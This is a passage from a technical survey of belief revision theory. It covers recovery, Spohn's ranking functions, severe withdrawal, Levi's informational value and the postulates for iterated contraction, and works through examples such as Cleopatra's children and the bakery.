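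If the machine halts from every configuration, each chain of steps ends in a configuration that nothing beats, and the limit assumption holds. If it runs forever from some configuration, it must return to an earlier one, because a tape of fixed length has finitely many configurations. One sentence can therefore describe exactly the configurations in the run, and the limit assumption fails because each of them has a successor that beats it. A program that could check the limit assumption could thus decide whether the machine halts from every configuration on tapes of every length, which no program can do in general.

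A program can still find a failure by trying one sentence after another until it reaches one with no most plausible calendar, but if there is no failure, it never finishes. So no finite set of recipes can produce exactly the acceptable orders. If one did, a program could confirm that an order is acceptable by generating the recipes' results until it found an equivalent one. The proof doesn't assume that the order also satisfies mirroring. Gaißer and colleagues leave open the case where it does, but expect the problem to remain undecidable.

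Several methods always give acceptable orders, though they don't produce every acceptable order. The simplest uses a finite list of cases, such as "it rains today", "it first rains tomorrow", "it first rains later" and "it never rains". Another ranks calendars by how soon a chosen sentence becomes true. This gives infinitely many ranks, followed by a last one for calendars where the sentence never becomes true.

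A third recipe extends Dalal's method. For each day, it counts the basic sentences on which two calendars differ, and it takes the largest count as the distance between them. A calendar's rank is its distance from the nearest calendar in [K]. Using the largest count instead of the total keeps the number of ranks finite but makes the ranking coarse. With "Mauricio swims" as the only basic sentence, the distance is always 0 or 1, so every calendar outside [K] has rank 1 and the person has to admit every counterexample.

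A second ranking can break some of these ties. For example, someone could first prefer calendars with an earlier last snowfall and then, among those that agree on its date, the ones closest to what they already believe. Gaißer and colleagues prove that an automaton can represent the combined order, and that if neither ranking allows endless descent, the combination doesn't either.

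## Adding only counterexample worlds, or every world up to their rank

A person who follows the standard rule admits only worlds where the abandoned belief α is false. This guarantees recovery, the postulate that giving up α and then adding it back restores every original belief. If α is false at every admitted world, adding α removes exactly those worlds and leaves [K]. ∎

This argument doesn't depend on the ranks. Anyone who rejects recovery therefore has to add some worlds where α is true, and needs a way to choose them.

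### Cleopatra's children

Recovery often seems right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who stops believing that they have a dollar in their pocket, and then believes it again, seems to return to their original beliefs.

Hansson's best-known case against recovery is about Cleopatra. Someone reads in a book that she had a son and a daughter, and believes both. A knowledgeable friend then tells them that the book is a historical novel, so they give up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later they learn from a reliable source that she did have one. It seems reasonable for them to accept this without regaining either the belief that she had a son or the belief that she had a daughter. But if their contraction satisfied recovery, they must now regain both beliefs.

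Choosing a different ranking doesn't help. The four worlds are "son and daughter", "son only", "daughter only" and "neither", and "Cleopatra had a child" is false only at "neither". The person has to admit that world, whatever its rank, and the standard rule doesn't let them admit any others. They then believe that if Cleopatra had any children, she had both a son and a daughter, although their only source for this is a book they know to be fiction.

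In another of Hansson's cases, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. They give up believing that he is a criminal, and so also that he is a mass murderer. Then they learn that George is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, recovery commits them to believing again that he is a mass murderer.

Critics of recovery still want some protection against needless losses. One proposal is core-retainment, which lets a person who gives up α drop a belief β only if β helps to imply α. More exactly, the belief set K must have a logically closed subset K′ that does not contain α but would imply it if β were added. Core-retainment implies recovery, although it looks weaker, and the proof is short.

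Suppose that β is in K and that the person who gives up α also drops "if α, then β". By core-retainment, some K′ lacks α but implies it once we add "if α, then β". So K′ contains the sentence "if (if α, then β), then α". This sentence is true whenever α is true and false whenever α is false, so it is equivalent to α, and K′ contains α after all. The person must therefore keep "if α, then β" for every β in K, and they regain β when they add α back. ∎

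### Giving up more than one belief

Spohn defends recovery in a chapter of *David Makinson on Classical Methods for Non-Classical Problems* (2014), edited by Hansson. He agrees with the critics about what people in such examples should end up believing, but thinks those people have done something more complicated than a single contraction.

In the version of the George case that Spohn discusses, a district attorney says there is no evidence that George is a criminal, and the listener later hears that the police have arrested him. Spohn treats "murderer", "lesser criminal" and "not a criminal" as points on one scale. A listener who believes George is a murderer would normally find "lesser criminal" less credible and "not a criminal" less credible still, so the ranks might be 0, 1 and 2.

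If the listener gives up only "George is a criminal", they lower the rank of "not a criminal" to 0 and leave "lesser criminal" at 1. They then think that George is either a murderer or not a criminal at all. Spohn thinks that people don't understand the attorney this way. They hear "no evidence that he is a criminal, let alone a murderer", so they first give up "murderer", which leaves "murderer" and "lesser criminal" at 0 and "not a criminal" at 1. They then give up "criminal", which puts all three at 0. When they hear about the arrest, they conclude only that George is some kind of criminal. Both contractions satisfy recovery, but adding "criminal" back reverses only the second.

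The order matters because a listener who gave up "criminal" first would lose "murderer" at the same time, so giving up "murderer" afterwards would change nothing.

Spohn uses the same approach to defend conjunctive overlap. In an example of Hansson's, a student believes that Accra and Bangui are both national capitals. If the student names one of them and the teacher looks angry, the student loses that belief but keeps the other, and so still believes that at least one is a capital. If the student names both and gets the same look, Hansson says, the student loses even the belief that at least one is a capital. Conjunctive overlap forbids this if the student has given up "both are capitals". But Spohn suggests that the student may have given up "Accra is a capital" and then "Bangui is a capital", which would explain the result.

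Spohn's chapter doesn't discuss Cleopatra, but the calculation for the two capitals also applies to the son and the daughter if the reader's beliefs in them are equally firm and independent.

| World | Rank at first | After giving up "son" | After also giving up "daughter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| son and daughter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| son only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| daughter only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 2 | 1 | 0 |

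At each step, the person lowers the ranks of all the counterexamples equally until the lowest is 0. At the end they have no opinion about Cleopatra's children, and if they then learn that she had a child, they form no view about whether it was a son or a daughter.

In Levi's main example against recovery, someone believes that a coin was tossed and landed heads, begins to doubt that anyone tossed it, and then finds that the doubt was unfounded. Levi thinks they should now have no opinion about how the coin landed. Spohn replies that "it landed heads" presupposes "it was tossed", and that people who withdraw a presupposition also explicitly withdraw whatever depends on it.

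Spohn contrasts this with "Jim quit smoking", which splits into "Jim used to smoke" and "Jim doesn't smoke now". A person who doubts that Jim ever smoked can still believe that he doesn't smoke now. If the doubt goes away, they will rightly believe again that he quit. "John won the race" doesn't split this way, because it is unclear what John could have done that would count as winning if there was no race.

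Makinson had explained the George case differently. In his view, the listener believes "if George is a criminal, he is a murderer" only because they believe he is a murderer, so they should lose both beliefs together. Makinson accepts recovery for a bare set of sentences but rejects it once we also represent which beliefs support which. Spohn is suspicious of "only because", since people rarely have a single reason for a belief. He adds that a ranking function already represents reasons, so it is not a bare set of sentences.

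Spohn's reply is convincing about Cleopatra, because the friend's news discredits everything the person took from the book, and "she had a child" is only one part of that. But it makes the theory less informative about real cases, because someone has to work out which sentences a piece of news calls into question, and in what order, before the ranking rule can be applied. Spohn accepts this and calls for systematic study of how people interpret such messages. When a person drops a belief only for the sake of argument, recovery seems right, since they should get all their old beliefs back once they stop supposing they might be wrong.

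### Severe withdrawal

Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, give up recovery and let the ranking decide which other worlds to admit. A person who gives up α finds the lowest-ranked counterexamples and admits every world ranked no higher than they are, whether α is true there or not:

[K÷÷α] = {w : κ(w) ≤ κ(¬α)}.

We write K÷÷α for the result, to distinguish it from the standard K÷α. If α is a logical truth, K stays as it is.

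Rott and Pagnucco argue that if a person admits one world, they should also admit every world they find at least as plausible. The person ranked the worlds before they had any reason to doubt α, and giving up α is no reason to start preferring worlds where α is false. Under the standard rule, a person follows the ranking when comparing counterexamples with one another but ignores it when comparing them with other worlds, and Rott and Pagnucco find no justification for this restriction. The usual defence is that a person should lose as few beliefs as possible, but AGM theorists have already compromised on that by admitting tied worlds together.

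In the shop example, the ranks of "open, bread", "open, no bread", "closed, bread" and "closed, no bread" are 0, 1, 2 and 2. Someone who gives up o (the shop is open) has to admit every world up to rank 2. That is all four worlds, so they have no beliefs left about the shop. Under the standard rule they would leave out "open, no bread" and keep "if open, then bread". Rott and Pagnucco would ask why they should rule out an open shop without bread while taking seriously two worlds that surprise them more.

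A belief β survives the severe withdrawal of α exactly when κ(¬β) > κ(¬α), because otherwise the admitted worlds include one where β is false. The person keeps the beliefs they hold more firmly than α and loses all the others, whatever their content.

Severe withdrawal gives the expected answer about Cleopatra in one step. With the ranks 0, 1, 1 and 2, giving up "she had a child" admits all four worlds. Severe withdrawal can also agree with recovery where recovery seems right. Spohn imagines that the only crime in question is a murder, so George either committed it or is innocent. "Lesser criminal" then has a high rank, say 5, while "not a criminal" has rank 2. Someone who gives up "criminal" adds only the world "not a criminal", so when they hear about the arrest, they rightly conclude that George is the murderer.

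We can't use examples of revision to decide which rule is better, because both rules lead to the same revisions. When a person gives up α and then accepts ¬α, they discard every world where α is true, and the worlds left are the lowest-ranked counterexamples under either rule.

Rott and Pagnucco describe an even more drastic operation that yields the same revisions, which they call "iron-fisted". The person admits the lowest-ranked counterexamples and every world where α is true, and so keeps only beliefs that follow from α, the sentence they wanted to give up. Rott and Pagnucco reject this as counterintuitive.

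### The car and *The Tempest*

The main objection to severe withdrawal is that it connects beliefs that have nothing to do with each other. Let p and q be any two beliefs that are not logical truths. Either κ(¬p) ≤ κ(¬q) or κ(¬q) ≤ κ(¬p). In the first case, a person who gives up q admits every world up to rank κ(¬q), and these include a world where p is false, so they lose p as well. In the second case, a person who gives up p loses q. ∎

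This property is called expulsiveness. It holds because the sets of admitted worlds are nested, with each set containing all the smaller ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Suppose the worlds have the following ranks.

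| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| car in front, Shakespeare the author | 0 |
| car elsewhere, Shakespeare the author | 1 |
| car in front, someone else the author | 10 |
| car elsewhere, someone else the author | 11 |

If she comes to doubt Shakespeare's authorship, under the standard rule she admits only the world with rank 10, so she still believes that her car is in front of the house. Under severe withdrawal she also has to admit the world with rank 1, so she loses her belief about the car. She would also lose every other belief that she holds no more firmly than Shakespeare's authorship. Rott and Pagnucco acknowledge that this is undesirable and call it "the bitter pill" that comes with their principles.

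According to Fermé, Garapa, Nayak and colleagues (2024), Lindström and Rabinowicz thought that a reasonable contraction should lie between the AGM result and severe withdrawal. Fermé and colleagues study operations of this kind, which they call ring withdrawals.

A compromise that handles every example is hard to find. Suppose a person admits every world with exactly the rank κ(¬α), along with [K]. The scholar who doubts Shakespeare's authorship then admits only the world with rank 10, and keeps her belief about the car. But with the ranks 0, 1, 1 and 2, the reader of the novel admits only "neither", and believes again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter as soon as they learn that she had a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia's July 2026 revision still describes the search for a plausible contraction of belief sets without recovery as an open issue.

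### What severe withdrawal costs in bits

Casini and Straccia adapt severe withdrawal to their framework. The person admits every world that is at least as probable as the most probable counterexample. The loss in bits is log₂(1 + P(M)/P(K)), as for the standard rule, but M now contains every admitted world outside [K], including those where α is true. Severe withdrawal therefore never loses less information than the standard rule. In the shop example, with probabilities 3/7, 2/7, 1/7 and 1/7, a person who gives up o loses log₂(5/3), or about 0.74 bits, under the standard rule and log₂(7/3), or about 1.22 bits, under severe withdrawal, which is everything they knew.

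The size of the difference depends on the belief, as Casini and Straccia's bird example shows. The worlds outside [K] now include the worlds with flightless birds and the two worlds with flying penguins that are not birds, which have probabilities 0.07 and 0.03.

| Belief given up | Bits lost, standard rule | Bits lost, severe withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| The animal flies | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| The animal is a bird | 0.26 | 1.47 |

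When the person gives up "it flies", the most probable counterexamples are the two worlds with probability 0.20. No other world outside [K] is as probable, so the two rules agree. When they give up "it is a bird", the most probable counterexample has probability 0.07. Under the standard rule they admit only that world, so they are no longer sure that the animal is a bird but still believe that it flies. Under severe withdrawal they also admit all the worlds where it is a flightless bird, because these are more probable, so they stop believing that it flies.

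The person believes "it is a bird" more firmly than "it flies", since the counterexamples to it are less probable. Under the standard rule, giving up the firmer belief loses fewer bits, because the world they add is so improbable. Under severe withdrawal, giving up a firmer belief never loses fewer bits than giving up a weaker one, since the person adds at least as many worlds.

### Levi's informational value

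Levi reached the same operation by a different route, arguing in *Mild contraction* (2004) that a person should judge a contraction by the value of the information they lose. Some information may have no value, such as the belief that Cleopatra had either no children or both a son and a daughter.

A person who reasons this way needs more options than the candidates. Levi uses saturatable contractions, which are logically closed subsets of K that do not contain α but would settle every question if the person added ¬α. The worlds of a saturatable contraction are the worlds in [K], exactly one counterexample, and any number of other worlds where α is true. With m counterexamples, and k worlds outside [K] where α is true, there are m · 2ᵏ saturatable contractions but only m candidates. The person at the shop who gives up o can choose among four saturatable contractions, because they can add "open,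 no bread" to either of the two candidates or leave it out.

Arló-Costa and Levi, in *A Complete Characterization of a Notion of Contraction Based on Information-Value* (2004), set out conditions on a measure of informational value V. One condition is that a stronger belief set is worth at least as much as a weaker one. If it were always worth more, each candidate would be worth more than every other saturatable contraction with the same counterexample, so the person would choose only candidates and recovery would hold.

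Another condition deals with Doyle's objection that what several equally good options have in common may be worse than any of them. Arló-Costa and Levi agree that this can happen with familiar measures, such as 1 minus the probability of a belief set. With the shop probabilities above, a person who gives up o could keep b (there is bread) or "open if and only if bread", and each result has the value 3/7. Their common part has the value 2/7, so suspending judgement would be an inferior choice. Arló-Costa and Levi therefore require that when several saturatable contractions have equal value, their common part has that value too. Levi calls such a measure "damped".

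Arló-Costa and Levi strengthen this requirement so that the common part of any two contractions has the lower of their values. Suspending judgement between the two then loses no more value than choosing the less valuable one. The stronger requirement leads to severe withdrawal.

Give each world w outside [K] the value of the belief set whose worlds are [K] and w. A belief set that adds several worlds to [K] then has the value of the least valuable world added. To give up α, the person has to admit a counterexample, so they can do no better than the value v of the most valuable one. They can also add any worlds where α is true and whose value is at least v, at no further cost. The best saturatable contractions therefore consist of [K], one counterexample of value v, and any selection of these other worlds. By suspending judgement between all of them, the person admits every world whose value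 is at least v. If we rank the worlds so that more valuable ones have lower ranks, these are the worlds ranked no higher than the lowest counterexamples. ∎

Levi calls the operation mild because it gives up as little value as possible, and Rott and Pagnucco call it severe because the person loses so many beliefs. The derivation depends on suspending judgement between all the best options. A person who instead chose the strongest of them would consider only candidates, lose no more value, and get the standard AGM result. So severe withdrawal is compatible with the measure of value but does not follow from it alone.

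Levi's general approach doesn't depend on damped value. In *Levi Contractions and AGM Contractions*, Hansson and Olsson (1995) studied selection among saturatable contractions using any measure that never gives a stronger belief set a lower value. They proved that this method satisfies conjunctive overlap and conjunctive inclusion, but not recovery. They left open which postulates characterise it exactly, and *A Representation Result for Value-based Contraction* (2018) gives a list with a proof that it is complete.

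Casini and Straccia say the relation between their Principle of Minimal Surprise and Levi's approach is still unclear. The two methods start from different options and seem to have opposite aims. Levi has a person look for the most valuable saturatable contraction, while Casini and Straccia have a person look for the least surprising candidate.

Neither method works when combined with parts of the other. Someone who looked for the least surprising saturatable contraction would add every possible world where α is true, because each one makes the result more probable. This is the iron-fisted withdrawal that Rott and Pagnucco reject. Someone who used surprisal as the measure of value would add no such worlds and choose the least probable counterexample, such as a magpie having taken their missing keys.

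If the damped value of a contraction depends only on the probability of the least probable world it adds to [K], and rises with that probability, Levi's method gives Casini and Straccia's version of severe withdrawal. They also prove that every severe withdrawal comes from some probability distribution. This doesn't show that probability is the right measure of value. An astronomer may think it quite likely that a favourite theory is false, and still lose a lot of valuable information by giving it up.

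## Ranks after a contraction and repeated contractions

Suppose the person at the shop, who gives the four worlds the ranks 0, 1, 2 and 2, has just given up the belief that there is bread (b). They still believe that the shop is open (o), but then begin to doubt that too. To give it up, they have to compare the two "closed" worlds. Their new belief set doesn't distinguish between them, because it contains only the consequences of o, so they need new ranks.

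The AGM postulates leave this gap because they relate one belief set to another, and neither set includes the order that guides the change. Spohn traces the problem to categorical matching, Gärdenfors and Hans Rott's name for the principle that a change should end with the same kind of thing it began with. Someone who starts with a ranking should therefore end with one.

### Shifting the counterexamples

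The reader of the Cleopatra novel got new ranks by Spohn's rule. To give up α, the rule lowers the rank of every counterexample world by κ(¬α) and leaves the other ranks unchanged. The lowest counterexamples then tie with the worlds of [K] at rank 0, so the new beliefs are the same as under the standard rule. The remaining counterexamples also get lower ranks, which affects the next change.

The contraction changes the ranks of the two groups relative to each other, but not the differences in rank between worlds within each group. So whatever the person would have believed on the supposition that α is true, or on the supposition that it is false, they would still believe just as firmly.

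The shift is a special case of a more general rule, which Spohn modelled on Richard Jeffrey's rule for changing probabilities:

κ′(B) = min{κ(B|α), κ(B|¬α) + x}.

The number x is how firmly the person ends up believing α. Contraction is the case x = 0, where they end up believing neither α nor ¬α. If x is above 0, they end up believing α, and their old ranks don't determine how firmly.

The firmness x does not affect what the person believes immediately afterwards, but it can affect what they believe later. Suppose that two people with the shop ranks learn that there is no bread, one with firmness 1 and the other with firmness 3. Both now believe that the shop is open without bread. For the first person, "open, bread" and "closed, no bread" both have rank 1, while for the second they have ranks 3 and 1. If both then learn that the shop is open if and only if it has bread, the first has no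 belief about whether it is open, and the second concludes that it is closed. Contraction involves no such choice, so the original ranks determine the result of every step in a series of contractions.

### When the order matters

Here are the shop ranks when the person gives up o and then b, and when they give up b and then o.

| World | At first | After giving up o | Then b | After giving up b | Then o |
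|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "open, bread" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "open, no bread" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "closed, bread" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| "closed, no bread" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the person gives up o first, they lose b as well, so giving up b afterwards changes nothing. They end with "if open, then bread". If they give up b first, they keep o, and all the worlds without bread move down in rank, which puts "closed, no bread" at rank 1. When they then give up o, they admit only that world and end with "if bread, then open".

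Spohn states exactly when the order of giving up α and β makes a difference to the final beliefs. It does so when all of these conditions hold:

- The person believes both α and β.
- On the supposition that one of them is false, the person would not disbelieve the other. That is, κ(β|¬α) = 0 or κ(α|¬β) = 0.
- α is a reason for β, in the sense that κ(¬β|¬α) < κ(¬β|α).

The shop example meets all three conditions. The person believes o and b, would have no opinion about bread if the shop were closed, and disbelieves "no bread" to degree 1 if the shop is open but to degree 0 if it is closed.

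We can see where the conditions come from by writing p for the rank of "α but not β", q for the rank of "β but not α", and r for the rank of "neither". Suppose that r is at least as large as p and q, and that the person gives up α first. They subtract q from the ranks of the worlds where α is false, which leaves "neither" at r − q. If r is below p + q, then r − q is less than p, so when they give up β they subtract only r − q from the ranks of the worlds where β is false. "α but not β" stays above 0, at p + q − r, so they keep "if α, then β". In the reverse order, "β but not α" ends at p + q − r, and they keep "if β, then α". If r is p + q or more, "α but not β" and "β but not α" both end at 0 in either order.

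When α and β are independent, r equals p + q. The reader of the novel about Cleopatra believed in the son and the daughter independently, so doubting the daughter first would have led to the same state of mind.

### Moving fewer worlds, or moving them further

Other methods besides the shift also give new ranks that fit the new beliefs. On the natural approach, the person moves the lowest counterexamples to rank 0 and leaves every other world alone. This is the contraction counterpart of a revision rule by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. On the moderate approach, the person also moves the lowest counterexamples to 0, and then puts all the remaining counterexamples ahead of all the remaining worlds where α is true. Both approaches use only the order of the worlds.

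After the person at the shop gives up b, the three approaches give these ranks.

| World | Shift | Natural | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "open, bread" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "open, no bread" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "closed, bread" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "closed, no bread" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| What remains after also giving up o | if bread, then open | only logical truths | if bread, then open |

In this example, the natural approach makes the person lose every belief about the shop, even though it changes the fewest ranks and so looks the most conservative. It also changes their conditional opinions. Before the change, on the supposition that there was no bread, they disbelieved to degree 1 that the shop was closed. Afterwards they disbelieve it to degree 2, although they only stopped believing there was bread.

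The moderate approach errs in the other direction. Suppose someone's baker almost always leaves bread in the shop overnight, so that "closed, no bread" has rank 5 and the other ranks are as before. When they give up b, the shift lowers that world to 4, which is still above "closed, bread" at 2. The moderate approach instead makes "closed, no bread" more plausible than "closed, bread". If they then learn that the shop is closed, they conclude that it has no bread, though before giving up b they would have concluded that it had some. Suspending judgement about bread shouldn't have that effect.

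Research on long-run learning gives some support to larger changes in rank. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, uses moderate contraction to model how a neural network with binary inputs and outputs changes during training. He cites a result by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets that, under suitable assumptions, the revision rule corresponding to moderate contraction can eventually find the truth wherever any learning method could. Natural revision can't always do this. But the result concerns what people conclude from a long stream of true information, so it has little bearing on a person who is only losing beliefs.

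### Contractions that preserve conditional beliefs

Kern-Isberner and colleagues start from a principle of conditional preservation. In its simplest form, if two worlds agree on whether they verify, break or fall outside the rule that the person is changing, their ranks must change by the same amount. The principle applies to default rules as well as to plain sentences. To give up "if A, then normally B", the person adds one number, γ⁺, to the ranks of the worlds that verify the rule and another, γ⁻, to those of the worlds that break it. They then add a constant to all the ranks so that the lowest is 0. They have given up the rule if

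γ⁻ − γ⁺ ≤ κ(A ∧ B) − κ(A ∧ ¬B).

Many pairs of numbers meet this condition, so there is a family of these operations, which the paper calls c-contractions. In the paper's example, the lowest flightless penguin has rank 1 and the lowest flying penguin has rank 2, so the person believes that penguins normally don't fly. They can give up this belief by lowering the ranks of all flying penguins by 1 or by raising the ranks of all flightless ones by 1. Either way, they end up with no opinion on whether a penguin flies. A flightless bird that is not a penguin has rank 1 before and after either change. So if the person lowered the flying penguins and then meets a flightless bird, they will think that it may be a penguin, but if they raised the flightless ones, they will conclude that it isn't.

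The condition also allows much larger changes. If the person lowers the flying penguins by 3, a flying penguin becomes the least surprising world of all, and they come to believe that the animal in question is one. (The published table adds 2 to all the ranks in this case, which leaves no world at 0. The correct constant is 1.)

For a single sentence α that the person believes, the AGM postulates remove this freedom and leave only Spohn's shift. The proof is short. By conditional preservation, all the worlds where α is true move by one amount and all the counterexamples by another. The worlds of [K] must stay at 0, so the first amount is 0. The lowest counterexamples must come down to 0, so the second is −κ(¬α). ∎

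So the natural and moderate approaches both violate conditional preservation. Anyone who accepts the principle, and thinks of ranks as numbers, has to shift.

### Postulates for repeated change

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl published the best-known conditions on repeated revision in 1997. Suppose a person learns α and then β, and let K be their whole state of mind, including the order of worlds.

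1. If β implies α, then (K∗α)∗β and K∗β contain the same beliefs. Learning something more specific makes the earlier, vaguer lesson redundant.
2. If β contradicts α, then (K∗α)∗β and K∗β contain the same beliefs. The later lesson cancels the earlier one.
3. If the person would believe α after learning β alone, they believe it after learning α and then β.
4. If the person would not rule out α after learning β alone, they do not rule it out after learning α and then β.

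Darwiche and Pearl proved that each postulate corresponds to a condition on how the order of worlds may change when the person learns α. The first condition preserves the order among worlds where α is true, and the second preserves the order among worlds where α is false. The third requires that a world where α is true stay more plausible than a world where α is false if it was more plausible before. The fourth requires that it stay at least as plausible if it was at least as plausible before.

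Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2017) gave the first direct counterpart for contraction in *On Iterated Contraction*. Their postulates compare the result of giving up a sentence with the result of giving up a disjunction that contains it, and are hard to read. Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2019), in *A Conditional Perspective for Iterated Belief Contraction*, replaced them with equivalent postulates about which beliefs a person would keep "even in the absence of" some other belief. These compare the result of giving up α and then β with the result of giving up β alone.

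| Postulate | Condition on the order after giving up α |
|---|---|
| If α is true at every counterexample to β, both routes leave open the same α-worlds. | Worlds where α is true keep their order. |
| If α implies β, both routes leave open the same counterexamples to β. | Counterexamples to α keep their order. |
| If γ is true at every counterexample to α and survives giving up β, it survives giving up α and then β. | A counterexample to α that was ahead of an α-world stays ahead. |
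| If γ is true at every α-world and survives giving up α and then β, it survives giving up β. | A counterexample to α that was level with an α-world, or ahead of it, does not fall behind. |

The third row shows how a condition on beliefs can constrain the order of worlds. Suppose w is a counterexample to α and is ahead of v, an α-world. Let β be the sentence that is false only at w and v, and let γ be "v is not the actual world". Giving up β alone admits w but not v, so γ survives. Since γ is true at every counterexample to α, the postulate requires that γ also survive when someone gives up α and then β. The second contraction therefore still admits w but not v, so w is still ahead of v after the contraction by α.

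Shifting, natural re-ranking and moderate re-ranking all satisfy the four conditions, so the postulates allow all three. In the shop example, the two "closed" worlds start out equally plausible. When the person gives up b, "closed, no bread" may stay as plausible as "closed, bread" or become more plausible. The rest of the order is fixed, so there are two acceptable new orders.

Revision allows more orders than contraction. If the same person learns that there is no bread, "open, no bread" must come first, and "open, bread" must stay ahead of "closed, bread". But "closed, no bread" may come before "open, bread", level with it, between it and "closed, bread", or level with "closed, bread", which makes four possible orders. Konieczny and Pino Pérez give an example with three contractions and five revisions, and conclude that no version of the Levi identity can produce every repeated revision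 from a repeated contraction. Single contractions and single revisions match one to one, but a contraction can only bring the new possibilities level with the old ones, while a revision can push them any distance ahead.

### How repeated contractions reveal the numbers

Single contractions reveal only the order of a person's ranks, so their numerical values can seem invented. Hild and Spohn (2008) argue in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* that repeated contractions reveal the rest. *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* gives a short version of the argument.

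The first step is to find out what a person counts as a reason. The three people who ranked the shop worlds in the same order but with different gaps reach different results when they give up o and then b.

| Ranks of "open, bread"; "open, no bread"; "closed, bread"; "closed, no bread" | What being open means for bread | What remains after giving up o and then b |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 6, 7 | a reason to believe in it | if open, then bread |
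| 0, 1, 2, 3 | irrelevant | only logical truths |
| 0, 1, 2, 10 | a reason against it | open or bread |

An observer who knows nothing about the numbers can read the person's reasons off the last column. In general, α counts against β exactly when "if α, then not β" or "if not α, then β" is left after the person gives up α, ¬α, β and ¬β in turn. (Giving up something they don't believe changes nothing.)

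The second step uses the same idea to compare gaps. Suppose someone believes their umbrella is at home. The possibility that it is on the bus has rank 5, at the office 6, at the café 7 and at the gym 9. An observer wants to know whether the gap between the café and the gym is larger than the one between the bus and the office. The observer asks the person to give up three beliefs in a row.

| Place | At first | After giving up "neither office nor bus" | Then "neither gym nor café" | Then "neither office nor gym" |
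|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| office | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| café | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| gym | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The first two steps reduce each pair to its gap, and the third compares the gaps. The person now thinks the umbrella may be at the office but still isn't at the gym, so the second gap is larger. If the gaps had been equal, the person would have thought it might be at either. A fourth step, giving up "neither bus nor café", covers cases where the gaps are in the opposite direction.

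Once an observer can compare any two gaps, they can measure ranks the way people measure length. They pick one gap as the unit, look for a run of propositions spaced one unit apart, and count how many units fit below a given proposition. The mathematics comes from the general theory of difference measurement. It requires that no rank be infinitely far above another, and that the person have opinions about at least six mutually exclusive propositions at every finite rank and about others that fill the gaps.

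Hild and Spohn prove that, under these conditions, a person's dispositions to repeated contraction fix the ranks up to a multiplicative constant. These dispositions can't determine the constant, because doubling all the ranks also doubles every amount the person subtracts, so the same worlds reach 0 at every step. Like lengths, ranks have a conventional unit, but their zero point and ratios are not conventional.

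The richness condition matters because the shop alone is not enough to distinguish a person with the ranks 0, 1, 2, 2 from one with 0, 5, 9, 9. After the first real contraction, at most two worlds are above 0, and from then on only their order affects what the person admits. That order is the same for both people, whichever belief they give up first.

Spohn compares the theorem to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result about utility. Economists came to accept numerical utilities after 1944, when the two showed that preferences over gambles determine them. Likewise, someone who accepts that people have dispositions to give up beliefs in sequence can't dismiss numerical ranks as arbitrary.

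This is a good answer to the charge, but only for people who shift. Someone who re-ranks naturally or moderately uses only the order of the worlds, and no series of contractions would reveal any gaps, because there are none to reveal. Whether ranks are meaningful therefore depends on whether people have, or should have, the right dispositions. Hild and Spohn's laws for those dispositions include conditions equivalent to Darwiche and Pearl's and two new ones:

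- Restricted commutativity: if two propositions that a person disbelieves can't both be true, the order in which they stop disbelieving them makes no difference, even to later changes.
- Path independence: in the same situation, the person can stop disbelieving the two one after the other, or first stop disbelieving "one or the other" and then whichever of the two they still disbelieve. Both routes lead to the same state of mind.

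Moderate re-ranking violates the first law, because the worlds that the person moved last always go to the front. Natural re-ranking satisfies both laws. It is excluded by the assumption that there are propositions to fill every gap, which makes no sense for someone who has only an order. A defender of natural re-ranking can therefore accept all of Hild and Spohn's laws and still deny that the numbers mean anything. The better argument against natural re-ranking is the shop example, in which the person lost every belief after doubting the bread and then the opening hours.

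### A distribution that never changes

Casini and Straccia avoid re-ranking altogether, because a person who follows their rule uses the same frequencies for every change.

For a series of contractions, a fixed probability distribution gives the same results as natural re-ranking. Each step adds the most probable counterexamples to the open worlds and leaves the rest where they were. The two approaches differ once a revision removes some open worlds, because natural re-ranking keeps those worlds near the front, while a fixed distribution returns them to the positions set by their probabilities.

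Casini and Straccia return to the person who believes that Bob has no pet and relies on the figures for Bob's country. If this person hears that Bob has no dog, they learn nothing new and still believe that he has no pet. But if they first hear that he has a dog, they conclude that he has only a dog, since that is more common than having both. If they then hear that he has no dog, the most probable worlds are "no pet" and "only a cat", at 30% each, and they no longer know whether he has a cat.

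This violates Darwiche and Pearl's second postulate, because the second report contradicts the first and should have cancelled it. Casini and Straccia prove that their revisions always satisfy the other three postulates, and they consider it reasonable to violate the second postulate here.

Whether it is reasonable depends on why the person believed that Bob had no pet. If Bob had told them so, and the report about the dog turned out to be a mistake, they should go back to believing him. A fixed distribution doesn't allow this, because it keeps no record that they once had evidence. If they learned instead that Bob had given the dog away, they would have reason to think he likes animals, and their doubt about a cat would make sense. But then they learned more from the first report than that Bob had a dog.

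Casini and Straccia also cite a case against the second postulate by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Someone who knows almost nothing receives an encyclopaedia and absorbs it all at once. They then hear that page 576 has a typo, and that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066, not 1606. The correction contradicts the encyclopaedia as a whole, so by the second postulate they should believe only what they would have believed after hearing the correction alone, which means forgetting everything else they had read.

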